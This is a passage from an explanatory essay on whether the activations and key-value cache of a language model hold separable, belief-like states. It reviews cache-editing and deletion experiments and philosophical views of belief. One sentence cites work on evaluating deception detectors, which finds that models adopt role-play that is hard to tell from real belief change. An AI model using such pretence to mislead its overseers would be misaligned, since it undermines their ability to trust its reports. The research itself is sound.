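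Li's work on stored conclusions shows a similar gap at a finer level. Using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features chosen from a large set, Li found a single feature that perfectly separated cases with opposite conclusions, such as cancelling an order or refusing to. But that feature alone could not control the decision, because the causal effect was spread over roughly 10 to 30 features. Removing only the most informative feature would therefore probably leave much of the conclusion's influence in place.

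Reading the conclusion involved fewer components than storing it. Twelve late-layer attention heads were enough to recover 0.78 of the decision, whereas twelve random heads recovered almost none. Switching off such heads might be an easier way to block the conclusion than erasing it, but those heads could also be reading other information from the context.

The swapping experiments provide better evidence of use than probes do, because they change the model's answer as the hypothesis predicts. Swapping two tags or drinks shows that the model uses a particular component of the activations. Much of the question remains open, however, because none of these experiments removed everything that a sentence had contributed to the rows after it.

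### Joining passages that a model has read separately

Engineers can also prevent the mixing by processing each document separately, storing its cache rows, and later rotating the keys to fit the document's position in a new prompt. Only the text that follows the documents, such as the question, can then attend to all of them. If the answers match those from an ordinary prefill, they didn't depend on mixing between the documents.

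Li tried this with "skills", such as a company policy or a description of a software tool. Each model processed a skill in isolation, and Li then inserted the resulting rows into another context. Li compared the logits, the scores that the model assigns to every possible next token before turning them into probabilities, with those from a fresh prefill. Across twelve models with up to 70 billion parameters, the cosine similarity between the two sets of logits was 0.90 to 0.999, where 1 means that they are proportional. Models that were competent at the task followed the inserted skill correctly in all 24 tests.

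A high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee the same answer. Suppose two candidate answers have logits of 10 and 9.9 after a fresh prefill, but 9.9 and 10 with the inserted rows. The preferred answer has changed, even though the cosine similarity between the pairs is 0.99995. With the inserted rows, Llama-3.1-70B made the same decision as after a fresh prefill 93 per cent of the time, with a cosine similarity of 0.997. Small differences could accumulate when models reasoned at length, and agreement between the chains of reasoning was only 0.31 to 0.78, although accuracy was comparable.

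Li also tested real conversations, using 1,540 questions about dialogues with a median length of about 19,700 tokens. Inserting a separately processed dialogue changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points in three Qwen3 models and lowered it by 2.7 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Each dialogue was processed as a single unit, so information could still mix between its sentences. The result shows that a model can process a long passage without the text before it, but not that the sentences within the passage are separable.

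These successes are compatible with Li's finding that outdated conclusions persist in later rows after a field-only edit. After a transplant, the inserted rows contain no conclusion drawn from the preceding text, but this does less harm than an outdated conclusion because the model can usually work out the missing one from the premises when it reaches the question.

### What needs to be recomputed

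Methods for joining cached passages differ in how many tokens they recompute. According to Li, CacheBlend recomputes about 15 per cent of the tokens, chosen to restore attention between passages, while EPIC recomputes only a few at the boundaries. Li found that recomputing a single token at the start of the inserted passage could be enough. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the cosine similarity from 0.94 to 0.994. The first tokens of a passage most need recomputing because they would ordinarily have attended to the text that is now missing.

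Ikeda and colleagues describe Block-Attention and KVLink as methods that instead fine-tune the model to handle separately computed passages better.

Small repairs work better in some settings than in others. *Memory as a Cache* (Wang and Liu, 2026) cites a 2026 comparison of methods for reusing cached passages, in which answer quality fell by 7 to 18 points relative to a full prefill.

How well separate processing works depends largely on whether the passages refer to each other. Li divided a memory of independent facts into as many as 16 separately processed blocks without changing any of Qwen3-4B's decisions. Li then tested Llama-3.1-8B on linked facts, where one line named the setting that decides a case and another gave that setting's value. Decisions matched those from a full prefill 76 per cent of the time when both lines were in the same block, but only 46 per cent when they were in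 different blocks. Splitting two independent facts lowered agreement by only 4 points.

The tests by Ikeda and colleagues follow the same pattern. gpt-oss-120b scored much lower on questions that required several documents when its system had processed each document alone. To find out whether irrelevant documents caused the lower scores, Ikeda and colleagues repeated the test with only the documents needed for the answer. Scores run from 0 to 1.

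| Dataset | No documents | All documents: together | Separately | Relevant documents only: together | Separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| MuSiQue | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

Removing the irrelevant documents narrowed the gap on all three datasets but didn't close it. This also left fewer documents to join, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing distractions. The table also shows that, with all the documents included, separate processing preserved between 56 and 82 per cent of the improvement gained from having the documents.

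Part of the remaining loss may come from unfamiliar input, because Ikeda and colleagues used an ordinary model trained on documents whose rows reflect the preceding text. A model trained from the start to process passages separately might learn to combine them differently.

### Exact deletion by construction

Wang and Liu trained models of this kind, with a design called SMem. It divides the context into blocks of 64 tokens and uses two sets of layers:

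- **The encoder** turns each block into memory rows, one per token. Attention in the encoder covers only the block itself, so the rows depend only on the block's text and position.
- **The reader** produces the next token. Its tokens can attend to earlier tokens in the current block and to the memory rows of earlier blocks. Reading never changes the memory.

Deleting a block from this memory leaves exactly what the memory would have contained if the model had never encoded that block, because no other row contains any trace of it. This holds for any parameter values, trained or not. The remaining blocks keep their original position numbers, so the result is more like rebuilding the memory with a gap in the positions than recomputing it from a shortened text.

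Wang and Liu found that in contexts of 512 blocks or more, SMem deleted a block and generated the next token at least 8.5 times faster than an ordinary transformer that recomputed everything after the block.

They also checked that the model's behaviour changed as expected. They planted a short "fact" in ordinary web text, an arbitrary eight-token key followed by a one-token value, and repeated the key at the end to see whether the model would supply the value. They ran 384 trials for each of 40 combinations of model, training method, text length and distance.

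With the block containing the planted fact in memory, the models gave the right value in 3 to 82 per cent of trials, depending on the combination. After Wang and Liu deleted that block, no combination had more than one correct answer in 384 trials. This matches the rate for a key that had never been in the text, which was zero to two decimal places. Deleting a neighbouring block instead changed accuracy by less than 4 points, so the effect was specific to the block with the fact.

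An arbitrary key and value are much simpler than a sentence about an order, and many of the success rates before deletion were low, so the experiment provides limited evidence of how well SMem stores information. These limitations matter less for deletion, because the deletion guarantee doesn't depend on what the block contains.

### What remains after an exact deletion

Exact deletion removes information only from the memory. Wang and Liu measured what remained in a separate experiment with small models that had learned to copy rare tokens from other blocks. In these models, the reader could also use the memory rows of its own block. Accuracy was about 60 per cent with the full memory and about 36 per cent after they deleted every block that contained the evidence. Of the 60 points, about 23 came from the deleted blocks, 18 from the memory of the target's own block, and 19 from the model's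 weights and the tokens in that block. Performance on tokens that the models could predict from nearby text barely changed.

A model can produce a proposition from information outside the deleted passage or by guessing, so the remaining 36 points are not a failure of deletion.

The design also lets a deleted block keep influencing the model in two other ways. First, text that the model wrote while the block was in memory stays in the context, as it does with recomputation. Second, the reader keeps temporary states for the current block, which it may have computed before the deletion. A system has to recompute these states, but they cover at most 64 tokens. In their speed tests, Wang and Liu recomputed them by running the reader on the final block after the deletion.

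### What separate encoding gives up

SMem has to be trained from scratch, so engineers can't add it to an existing model. The largest version Wang and Liu trained had about 1.4 billion parameters, and training was 15 to 24 per cent slower per processor than for an ordinary transformer.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. SMem's perplexity was between 4.7 per cent lower and 2.8 per cent higher than that of a transformer with the same kind of position encoding, an older kind in which the model learns a separate vector for each position. SMem's perplexity was 7.4 to 8.5 per cent higher than that of a transformer with rotary encoding, which many current models use. Adding rotary encoding to SMem reduced the difference to between 3.4 and 5.5 per cent.

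The design also moves work from encoding to reading. As with Set-Based Prompting, the rows for a word such as "he" can't reflect a name in another block, so the reader has to connect the two every time a question depends on it. A question that follows a chain of facts through several blocks needs several such connections. Wang and Liu argue that a reader that can hold only a few items at once needs about one round of reading per link, and they constructed a reader for which that many rounds is enough.

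Ordinary transformers can do some of this work before the question arrives. Li tested Qwen3-4B with a user's stored facts placed either before or after the rest of a session. Placing them after it gave the model less opportunity to draw conclusions in advance. The later placement did not change accuracy with 2,000 tokens of facts but lowered it by 16 points with 32,000. The two arrangements also put the facts at different distances from the question, so the reduced opportunity may not explain the whole drop.

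### How much depends on full attention

SMem uses the same components as other transformers, including attention, feed-forward networks and residual connections, so these components don't rule out separating one passage from another. In an ordinary decoder-only model, passages are hard to separate because every position can attend to all earlier positions in every layer. Wang and Liu call this a design choice, and their results suggest that giving it up raises perplexity moderately, at least in small models.

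Deleting a passage exactly requires limits on both the encoder and the reader, so encoding passages separately isn't enough. Wang and Liu describe earlier systems that encoded each passage alone but used a reader whose own tokens could attend to all the preceding text. An engineer could remove a passage's rows from such a system exactly, but the reader's states would still reflect the passage. Wang and Liu also trained a model in the style of Block-Attention, and for the same reason it didn't allow exact deletion.

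Even then, SMem separates blocks, not propositions. Within a block, the encoder lets every token attend to every other, including later ones. If the rule about pending orders and the status line fall in the same block, the rule's rows can reflect the status even though the rule comes first. A sentence may also span two blocks. Smaller blocks would help, and in a pilot experiment with small models, blocks of 16 tokens gave slightly better predictions than blocks of 64. A designer could in principle make each sentence its own block, so that deleting a sentence from the memory would be exact.

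Sentence-sized blocks would not make the propositions independent. In the duration example from Zhou and colleagues, an exact deletion of the first record would still leave the second without its unit, just as recomputation did. Full attention causes the traces that a deleted sentence leaves in later rows, but the second record's dependence on the first is in the text itself and would affect any reader.

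## What the evidence means for attributing beliefs to a model's context

A model could store each sentence separately and still have nothing that deserves to be called a belief. It could also have beliefs that no engineer can delete one at a time. What the experiments imply about belief therefore depends partly on what beliefs are. There are four main views about the information in a context:

- The sentences in the context are themselves the model's belief-like states.
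- The text is only a record or a piece of evidence, and the activations hold the model's attitudes.
- The activations produce the answers but have no parts that stand for single propositions, so the model has no beliefs about what its context describes.
- It doesn't matter what carries the information, because a system believes whatever best makes sense of its behaviour.

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have minds at all. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) avoids this dispute by introducing "generalized propositional attitudes", which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. All four views make sense for belief-like states of this kind.

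### Sentences as belief-like states

The case for attributing beliefs to the sentences in a model's context is strongest when nobody has altered the cache. The tokens then determine everything the model computes, and a developer can read, add or delete each sentence separately. In the whiteboard example of Levy and colleagues, it would likewise be natural to explain the person's actions by the words on the board.

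A sentence in the context doesn't determine which attitude the model takes towards it. "The order has shipped" could be a database entry, a customer's claim, a worked example or a line from a story. Chalmers points out that believing a proposition, wanting it to be true and supposing it for the sake of argument have very different effects on behaviour. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, and this role-play is hard to tell apart from a real change in their beliefs. Deleting a sentence might therefore end a pretence rather than remove a belief.

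The cache experiments raise another difficulty for the view that the records themselves are the belief-like states. After Zhou and colleagues masked the outdated records, models still answered most questions about the old state correctly, and far more than after recomputation. If the view were right, masking should have reduced those correct answers about as much as recomputation did. A defender could reply that the relevant text includes everything the model has read during the run, even sentences that were later hidden. But then a developer could hide a sentence without removing the belief, and the view would no longer offer the easy deletion that made it attractive.

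### Text as evidence and activations as attitudes

A newspaper article can give its reader a belief, but the reader may misread it, doubt it or remember it after throwing the paper away. A model might relate to the text in its context in the same way. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein propose that a model's activations refer to things in the world and can be true or false. They distinguish these temporary states from the model's weights and from the text it produces. They don't think such representations are enough for belief, because nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that models have these dispositions inconclusive.

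This view fits Cai and Cai's register experiment, in which the same visible text led to different answers depending on the activations. It also allows a model to have different attitudes to the same sentence, since the model could store a claim differently when it accepts it than when it only plays along.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, report directions in the activations that separate true statements from false ones, with the most encouraging results in individual attention heads. Moving the activations along these directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, although the directions were only moderately coherent. These results support the idea that activations can encode attitudes, but a truth direction might not distinguish a model that believes a sentence in its context from one that is pretending to believe it.

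The cache doesn't fit neatly into the usual division between occurrent and dispositional beliefs. Chalmers describes occurrent attitudes as active at a given time, and dispositional ones as usually inactive but able to become active. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, for example. Chalmers suggests that a neural network would have its occurrent attitudes in its activations and its dispositional ones in its weights. But the cache rows for "status: shipped" are activations that resemble a dispositional belief, because they may go unused for thousands of tokens until a question makes them relevant.

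A harder problem is deciding which activations count as beliefs. Cai and Cai could decode a register's state from rows even when the model failed to report it, and Kontonis and colleagues could partly decode a passcode that the model had no use for. If every decodable trace counted as a belief, a model would have many beliefs that never affected anything. Counting only information the model uses would exclude most of these, but then what counts as a belief would depend on the task, because a trace the model doesn't use for one question may matter for another.

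Chalmers proposes a long-term goal called thought logging, in which a second system would list a model's most important propositional attitudes as they change. An entry might record that the model judges, with a credence of 0.8, that a certain chess move will win. The log couldn't be complete, because anyone who believes that an order has shipped arguably also believes that either the order has shipped or the moon is made of cheese, and endlessly many similar propositions. He also describes mechanism logging, which would add the internal mechanisms responsible for each attitude. For the shipped order, the log could list several groups of cache rows as mechanisms under a single entry. An attitude can therefore have several vehicles, and erasing one of them may leave the attitude in place.

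### Eliminativism from weights to the cache

Ramsey and colleagues made their argument about human beliefs and the information that a network stores in its weights. A similar argument about context would show at most that the model itself has no such beliefs about what it has read, because a transformer isn't meant as a theory of human memory. Some of their replies to critics apply to context much better than others.

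One objection, from critics including Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins, was that a belief might be a pattern of activation. On their view, the values of the 1990 network's four hidden units when it processed "Dogs have fur" (21, 75, 73 and 12) could encode that proposition. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last and that people have many at once, whereas their 1990 network had at most one pattern at a time and lost it when the next input arrived. Most readers, for example, have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it.

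This reply doesn't work against a model with a KV cache. The cache holds patterns for thousands of tokens side by side and keeps them for the rest of the run. A run doesn't last years, but it is long enough for a model to acquire information, leave it unused and return to it later. The cache has the persistence the 1990 network lacked, but this doesn't show that each pattern encodes a separate proposition.

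Critics also suggested that the network might encode propositions separately in some unnoticed way. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that this was possible and that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to the critics to find one. Researchers have since found something close to such a code for short contexts. Feng and Steinhardt could replace one person's country without affecting the other's, and Prakash and colleagues could swap small records that linked a character, a container and a drink. Ramsey and colleagues' 1990 reply is stronger for long contexts, where Li's edits to one field mostly failed to change the decision.

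In a third exchange, Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested that the belief that dogs have fur might be the network's disposition to produce the right pattern when it receives that proposition. Ramsey and colleagues answered that these dispositions can't act separately, because the same weights produce all of them. This is still a serious problem for facts a model learned in training, but less so for facts in its context, because an attention head can attend to one cache row and not another, and an experimenter can block either.

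They also argued that networks with the same information, such as their own two, have nothing in common that could be used to state a psychological law. Two contexts in the same language model share all their weights, so researchers can check whether the model encodes the same content similarly in both. The probes of Feng, Russell and Steinhardt generalized from simple templates to other kinds of text, which suggests that the encoding is often similar.

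### How similar two states must be

The encodings don't need to be identical. Egan discusses an example from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, in which a network represents coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar using slightly different patterns that have only a family resemblance. The philosopher Martin Davies concluded that such a network can't have the concept of coffee in the ordinary sense, because no single state represents coffee in every case.

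The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the vector for "shipped" almost surely changes whenever anything earlier in the text changes, so the same state would practically never occur in two contexts. Requiring identical states would therefore almost rule out belief in language models. It makes more sense to require similar states with similar effects. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, weakens Davies's requirement in this way. A model can meet the weaker requirement by mapping inputs with similar meanings to nearby vectors and then processing them through a shared mechanism.

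Budding applies this idea to tacit knowledge, meaning rules that guide a system's behaviour without being explicitly represented. The main test is whether a single internal structure, a "causal common factor", produces a group of related answers. If it does, changing it should change all of them, whereas if the system has memorised each answer separately, a change should affect only one. Budding's main example is an experiment that edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The edited model also described walking past the Brandenburg Gate to reach the tower. Chalmers notes that such edits are fragile. For example, a model edited to place the tower in Rome doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with the tower's name.

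That evidence concerns facts in the weights, but the same test would work for context. An experimenter could change one state that might carry "status: shipped", then ask what the status is, whether the customer can cancel and whether to expect a parcel. Li's field-only edits changed near-verbatim lookups much more than decisions, which suggests that lookups and decisions often don't both depend on the field's own rows.

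### Discrete beliefs without discrete parts

Even if no small part of the cache stands for a proposition, eliminativism doesn't immediately follow. According to Egan, Ramsey and colleagues assume without argument that a representation can have effects only if it is a discrete part of the network. She compares beliefs with the gene for sickle cell anaemia. The gene plays a distinct role in causing the disease in genetics, but its complex chemical structure may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Similarly, a belief could have its own role in psychology without being a discrete part of a network.

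Egan also cites a simple network by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel in which one can add or delete a single representation even though its storage is distributed. KVEraser is a partial parallel in a real language model. It removed most of a passage's effect on the tested answers without changing any later row, though the passage might still influence other answers.

Folk psychology may also require less discreteness than Ramsey and colleagues suppose. Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, argues that it treats beliefs as partly discrete and partly dependent on each other, so some interference between neighbouring propositions would be normal. A lack of discreteness also wouldn't automatically mean that there are no beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues themselves explain that Copernicus showed earlier astronomers were very wrong about the planets without showing that the planets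 don't exist. They regard it as a judgement call whether a new theory corrects an old idea or eliminates it.

Eliminativism about context is therefore weaker than it first appears. Information mixes in the key-value cache, which makes some propositions hard to edit, but eliminativists also have to show that these propositions have no distinct roles. Several experiments have found distinct roles in simple cases.

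### Conclusions that outlive their premises

People can keep a belief after losing the evidence for it, which weakens the most tempting argument from the cache experiments to eliminativism. In those experiments, a model's decision often stays the same after the sentence that led to it is deleted, which seems to show that the sentence's content had become entangled with everything after it. Similarly, a person may know that a restaurant is closed on Mondays without remembering whether they read it on the door or heard it from a friend. In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that people rarely keep track of their original reasons for what they believe.

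If the model concluded while reading that the customer can't cancel, it may hold that conclusion as a separate state. Propositional modularity then predicts that the conclusion can remain after the status line is removed. If removing a premise always removed every conclusion drawn from it, the states would be less independent than modularity requires. Ramsey and colleagues also allow for this, since Clouseau may have worked out some time ago that the butler is lying and now be reporting a long-standing belief.

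This is compatible with the requirement that a clean intervention also remove a proposition's effects, because the two standards serve different purposes. Recomputation shows what the model would do if it had never learned that the order had shipped, whereas masking is closer to making it forget. A developer who has to remove a customer's private data needs the model to behave as if it had never seen the data, so a surviving conclusion is a failure. A philosopher who wants to know whether beliefs are discrete might expect the conclusion to survive.

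Replacing a premise differs from forgetting it. Harman held that people should give up a belief once they come to believe that their reasons for it are no good. After Li's field-only edits, the model had information that contradicted its old premise but usually kept the old decision. This resembles a person's failure to revise a conclusion, which is irrational but doesn't necessarily show that the person's beliefs aren't discrete. Folk psychology allows for people who don't use what they know. Ramsey and colleagues give the example of someone who has long believed that the keys are in the refrigerator but still looks for them in the bedroom.

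Survival alone therefore isn't evidence against modularity, but damage to unrelated propositions would be better evidence. Suppose that removing every trace of the order's status also left the model unable to give the customer's address, although neither fact follows from the other. If this happened with every removal method researchers tried, the two facts would probably not have separate states. Failure with only one method would be weak evidence, because that method might be too crude, as erasing a tag was in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments.

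Another kind of evidence would be an influence that no proposition explains. A leftover conclusion such as "this order can't be cancelled" should predictably affect the answers to many questions. If deleting the status line instead left effects that changed direction when the wording varied slightly, it would be hard to say what the remaining state represented. The extra numbers in Li and colleagues' needle test come closest to this, but a leftover positional mark might explain them.

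The cases of Zhou and colleagues are somewhere in between. The later rows helped models choose a visible name but rarely supplied a missing one. Similarly, a person may recognise a name on a list but be unable to recall it without the list, and we don't usually conclude that they have no beliefs.

### Which belief Clouseau used

Folk psychology assumes that there is normally a fact about whether Clouseau relied on the closed hotel, the cancelled train or both when he concluded that the butler is lying. Ramsey and colleagues argued that such a question makes no sense for their network. For a language model that reads the story in its context, an experimenter could investigate it as follows:

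1. Write three further versions of the story, in which the hotel is open, the train is running, or both. Keep the number of tokens the same.
2. Have the model process each version and store its cache.
3. In the original cache, replace the rows for the hotel sentence with those from the version with the open hotel, and measure how much less likely the model is to answer that the butler is lying. Do the same for the train sentence, and then for both.
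4. Repeat the test with the later rows, in case the model had already drawn the conclusion before the question.

If only the hotel swaps change the answer, the model used the information about the hotel. The causal mask alone can settle some cases. If the story mentions the hotel first and the rows before the train sentence already contain the conclusion, that conclusion can't have come from the train sentence.

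The results are harder to interpret when either premise is enough. Suppose an attention head processes the question, and its match scores after exponentiation are 99 for the hotel sentence and 1 for the train sentence. For simplicity, it attends to nothing else, and the value at each sentence would add 4 to the log-odds of "lying". The output is

$$0.99 \times 4 + 0.01 \times 4 = 4.$$

If the experimenter blocks the hotel sentence, the train sentence receives all the weight and the output is still 4. Blocking only the train sentence also leaves the output at 4. Each result suggests that the blocked sentence made no difference, but in the original run 99 per cent of the output came from the hotel sentence, and the train sentence was a backup.

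In folk psychology, a desire can also be a backup. In another example from Ramsey and colleagues, Alice goes to her office to talk to her research assistant. She also wants to send some e-mail, and this desire might have taken her there if she hadn't wanted to talk to him, but it played no part in what she did. To tell a backup from a cause in a model, an experimenter has to measure what each sentence contributed in the original run as well as what happens without it. If both match scores were 50, each sentence would contribute half, and the natural answer would be that the model used both.

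Sometimes there is no single answer to which premise a conclusion rests on. A component in a later layer might receive information from both premises and produce the same output, "the alibi is false", whether one or both are present. Its output then doesn't determine how much each premise contributed, and later layers may receive only the conclusion. This isn't a serious problem for folk psychology, which permits the answer "both" and doesn't assign percentages. It would become one if, for most of a model's inferences, researchers couldn't even tell which premises contributed.

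Redundancy is common in realistic tasks, including most of the agent runs that Cai and Cai examined. Asking the model for its reasons isn't reliable, since Chalmers notes that written reasoning often misrepresents the processes that produced an answer. He proposes reason logging, which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that played a substantial role in forming it. Experiments that swap cache rows could provide evidence for those links.

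### Beliefs fixed by interpretation

Interpretationism avoids much of this debate by holding that a system's beliefs are whichever ones make the best sense of its behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes a pure version, in which such an interpretation is enough for belief, from a supplemented version, in which the system must also meet background conditions. The pure version is very permissive, and some forms of it might imply that thermometers have beliefs.

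Chalmers uses the same idea to define a weaker notion, the quasi-belief. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) explains that a system has a quasi-belief exactly when interpretationism would attribute a belief to it, but the definition doesn't imply that the system really believes anything. We can then say that a model quasi-believes that an order has shipped, and predict that it will refuse to cancel the order, without first settling whether the model has a mind.

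Quasi-beliefs don't depend on what carries the information, so if KVEraser and recomputation make a model behave the same way on every question, the model has the same quasi-beliefs in both cases, however different the caches are. This is the strongest reason to say the choice between text and activations doesn't matter for belief.

The choice between visible text and cached activations still matters for finding out what a model quasi-believes. An interpreter who saw only the visible text in the register experiment couldn't have known which quasi-belief the model had. The abstract in the Simons Foundation's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes Chalmers's view that the quasi-agents people talk to are virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. That memory could be the transcript or the cache. The difference doesn't matter while the two agree, but if a system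 hides part of the text and keeps the later cache rows, the transcript and the cache may support different quasi-beliefs.

A model's behaviour can also support conflicting attributions of belief. After Li's field-only edit, Qwen3-8B acted on the old role when it answered immediately and on the new one when it reasoned first. An interpreter could say that the model has the new belief but sometimes fails to use it, or that it makes a different judgement on each occasion. Chalmers prefers to describe a model whose answers vary with the prompt as making different judgements at different times. Goldstein and Levinstein regard the stability of a model's outputs as the crucial question for whether it has beliefs and desires at all.

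Egan gives a reason to look beyond behaviour. She imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a person while Martian scientists remotely control its movements and speech. The robot's behaviour fits the generalisations of folk psychology, but its own beliefs don't cause that behaviour, and the robot may have no beliefs at all. On her account, belief requires internal states with the right causal roles, whatever those states are made of. A language model with an altered cache differs from the robot because the engineer changes its internal states but doesn't set its outputs directly, so the altered rows still produce the answer through the model's own processing.

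Behaviour still matters when we study internal states. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that claims about a model's internal states depend on evidence from its behaviour, and every experiment on the cache used the model's answers to find out what a stored state did. But behaviour alone leaves out part of what folk psychology describes. In the Clouseau example, a model that relied almost entirely on the hotel premise and a model that relied equally on both premises would give the same answer, even after we deleted either sentence. They could have the same quasi-beliefs but different reasons for their conclusion, and only their activations would show the difference.
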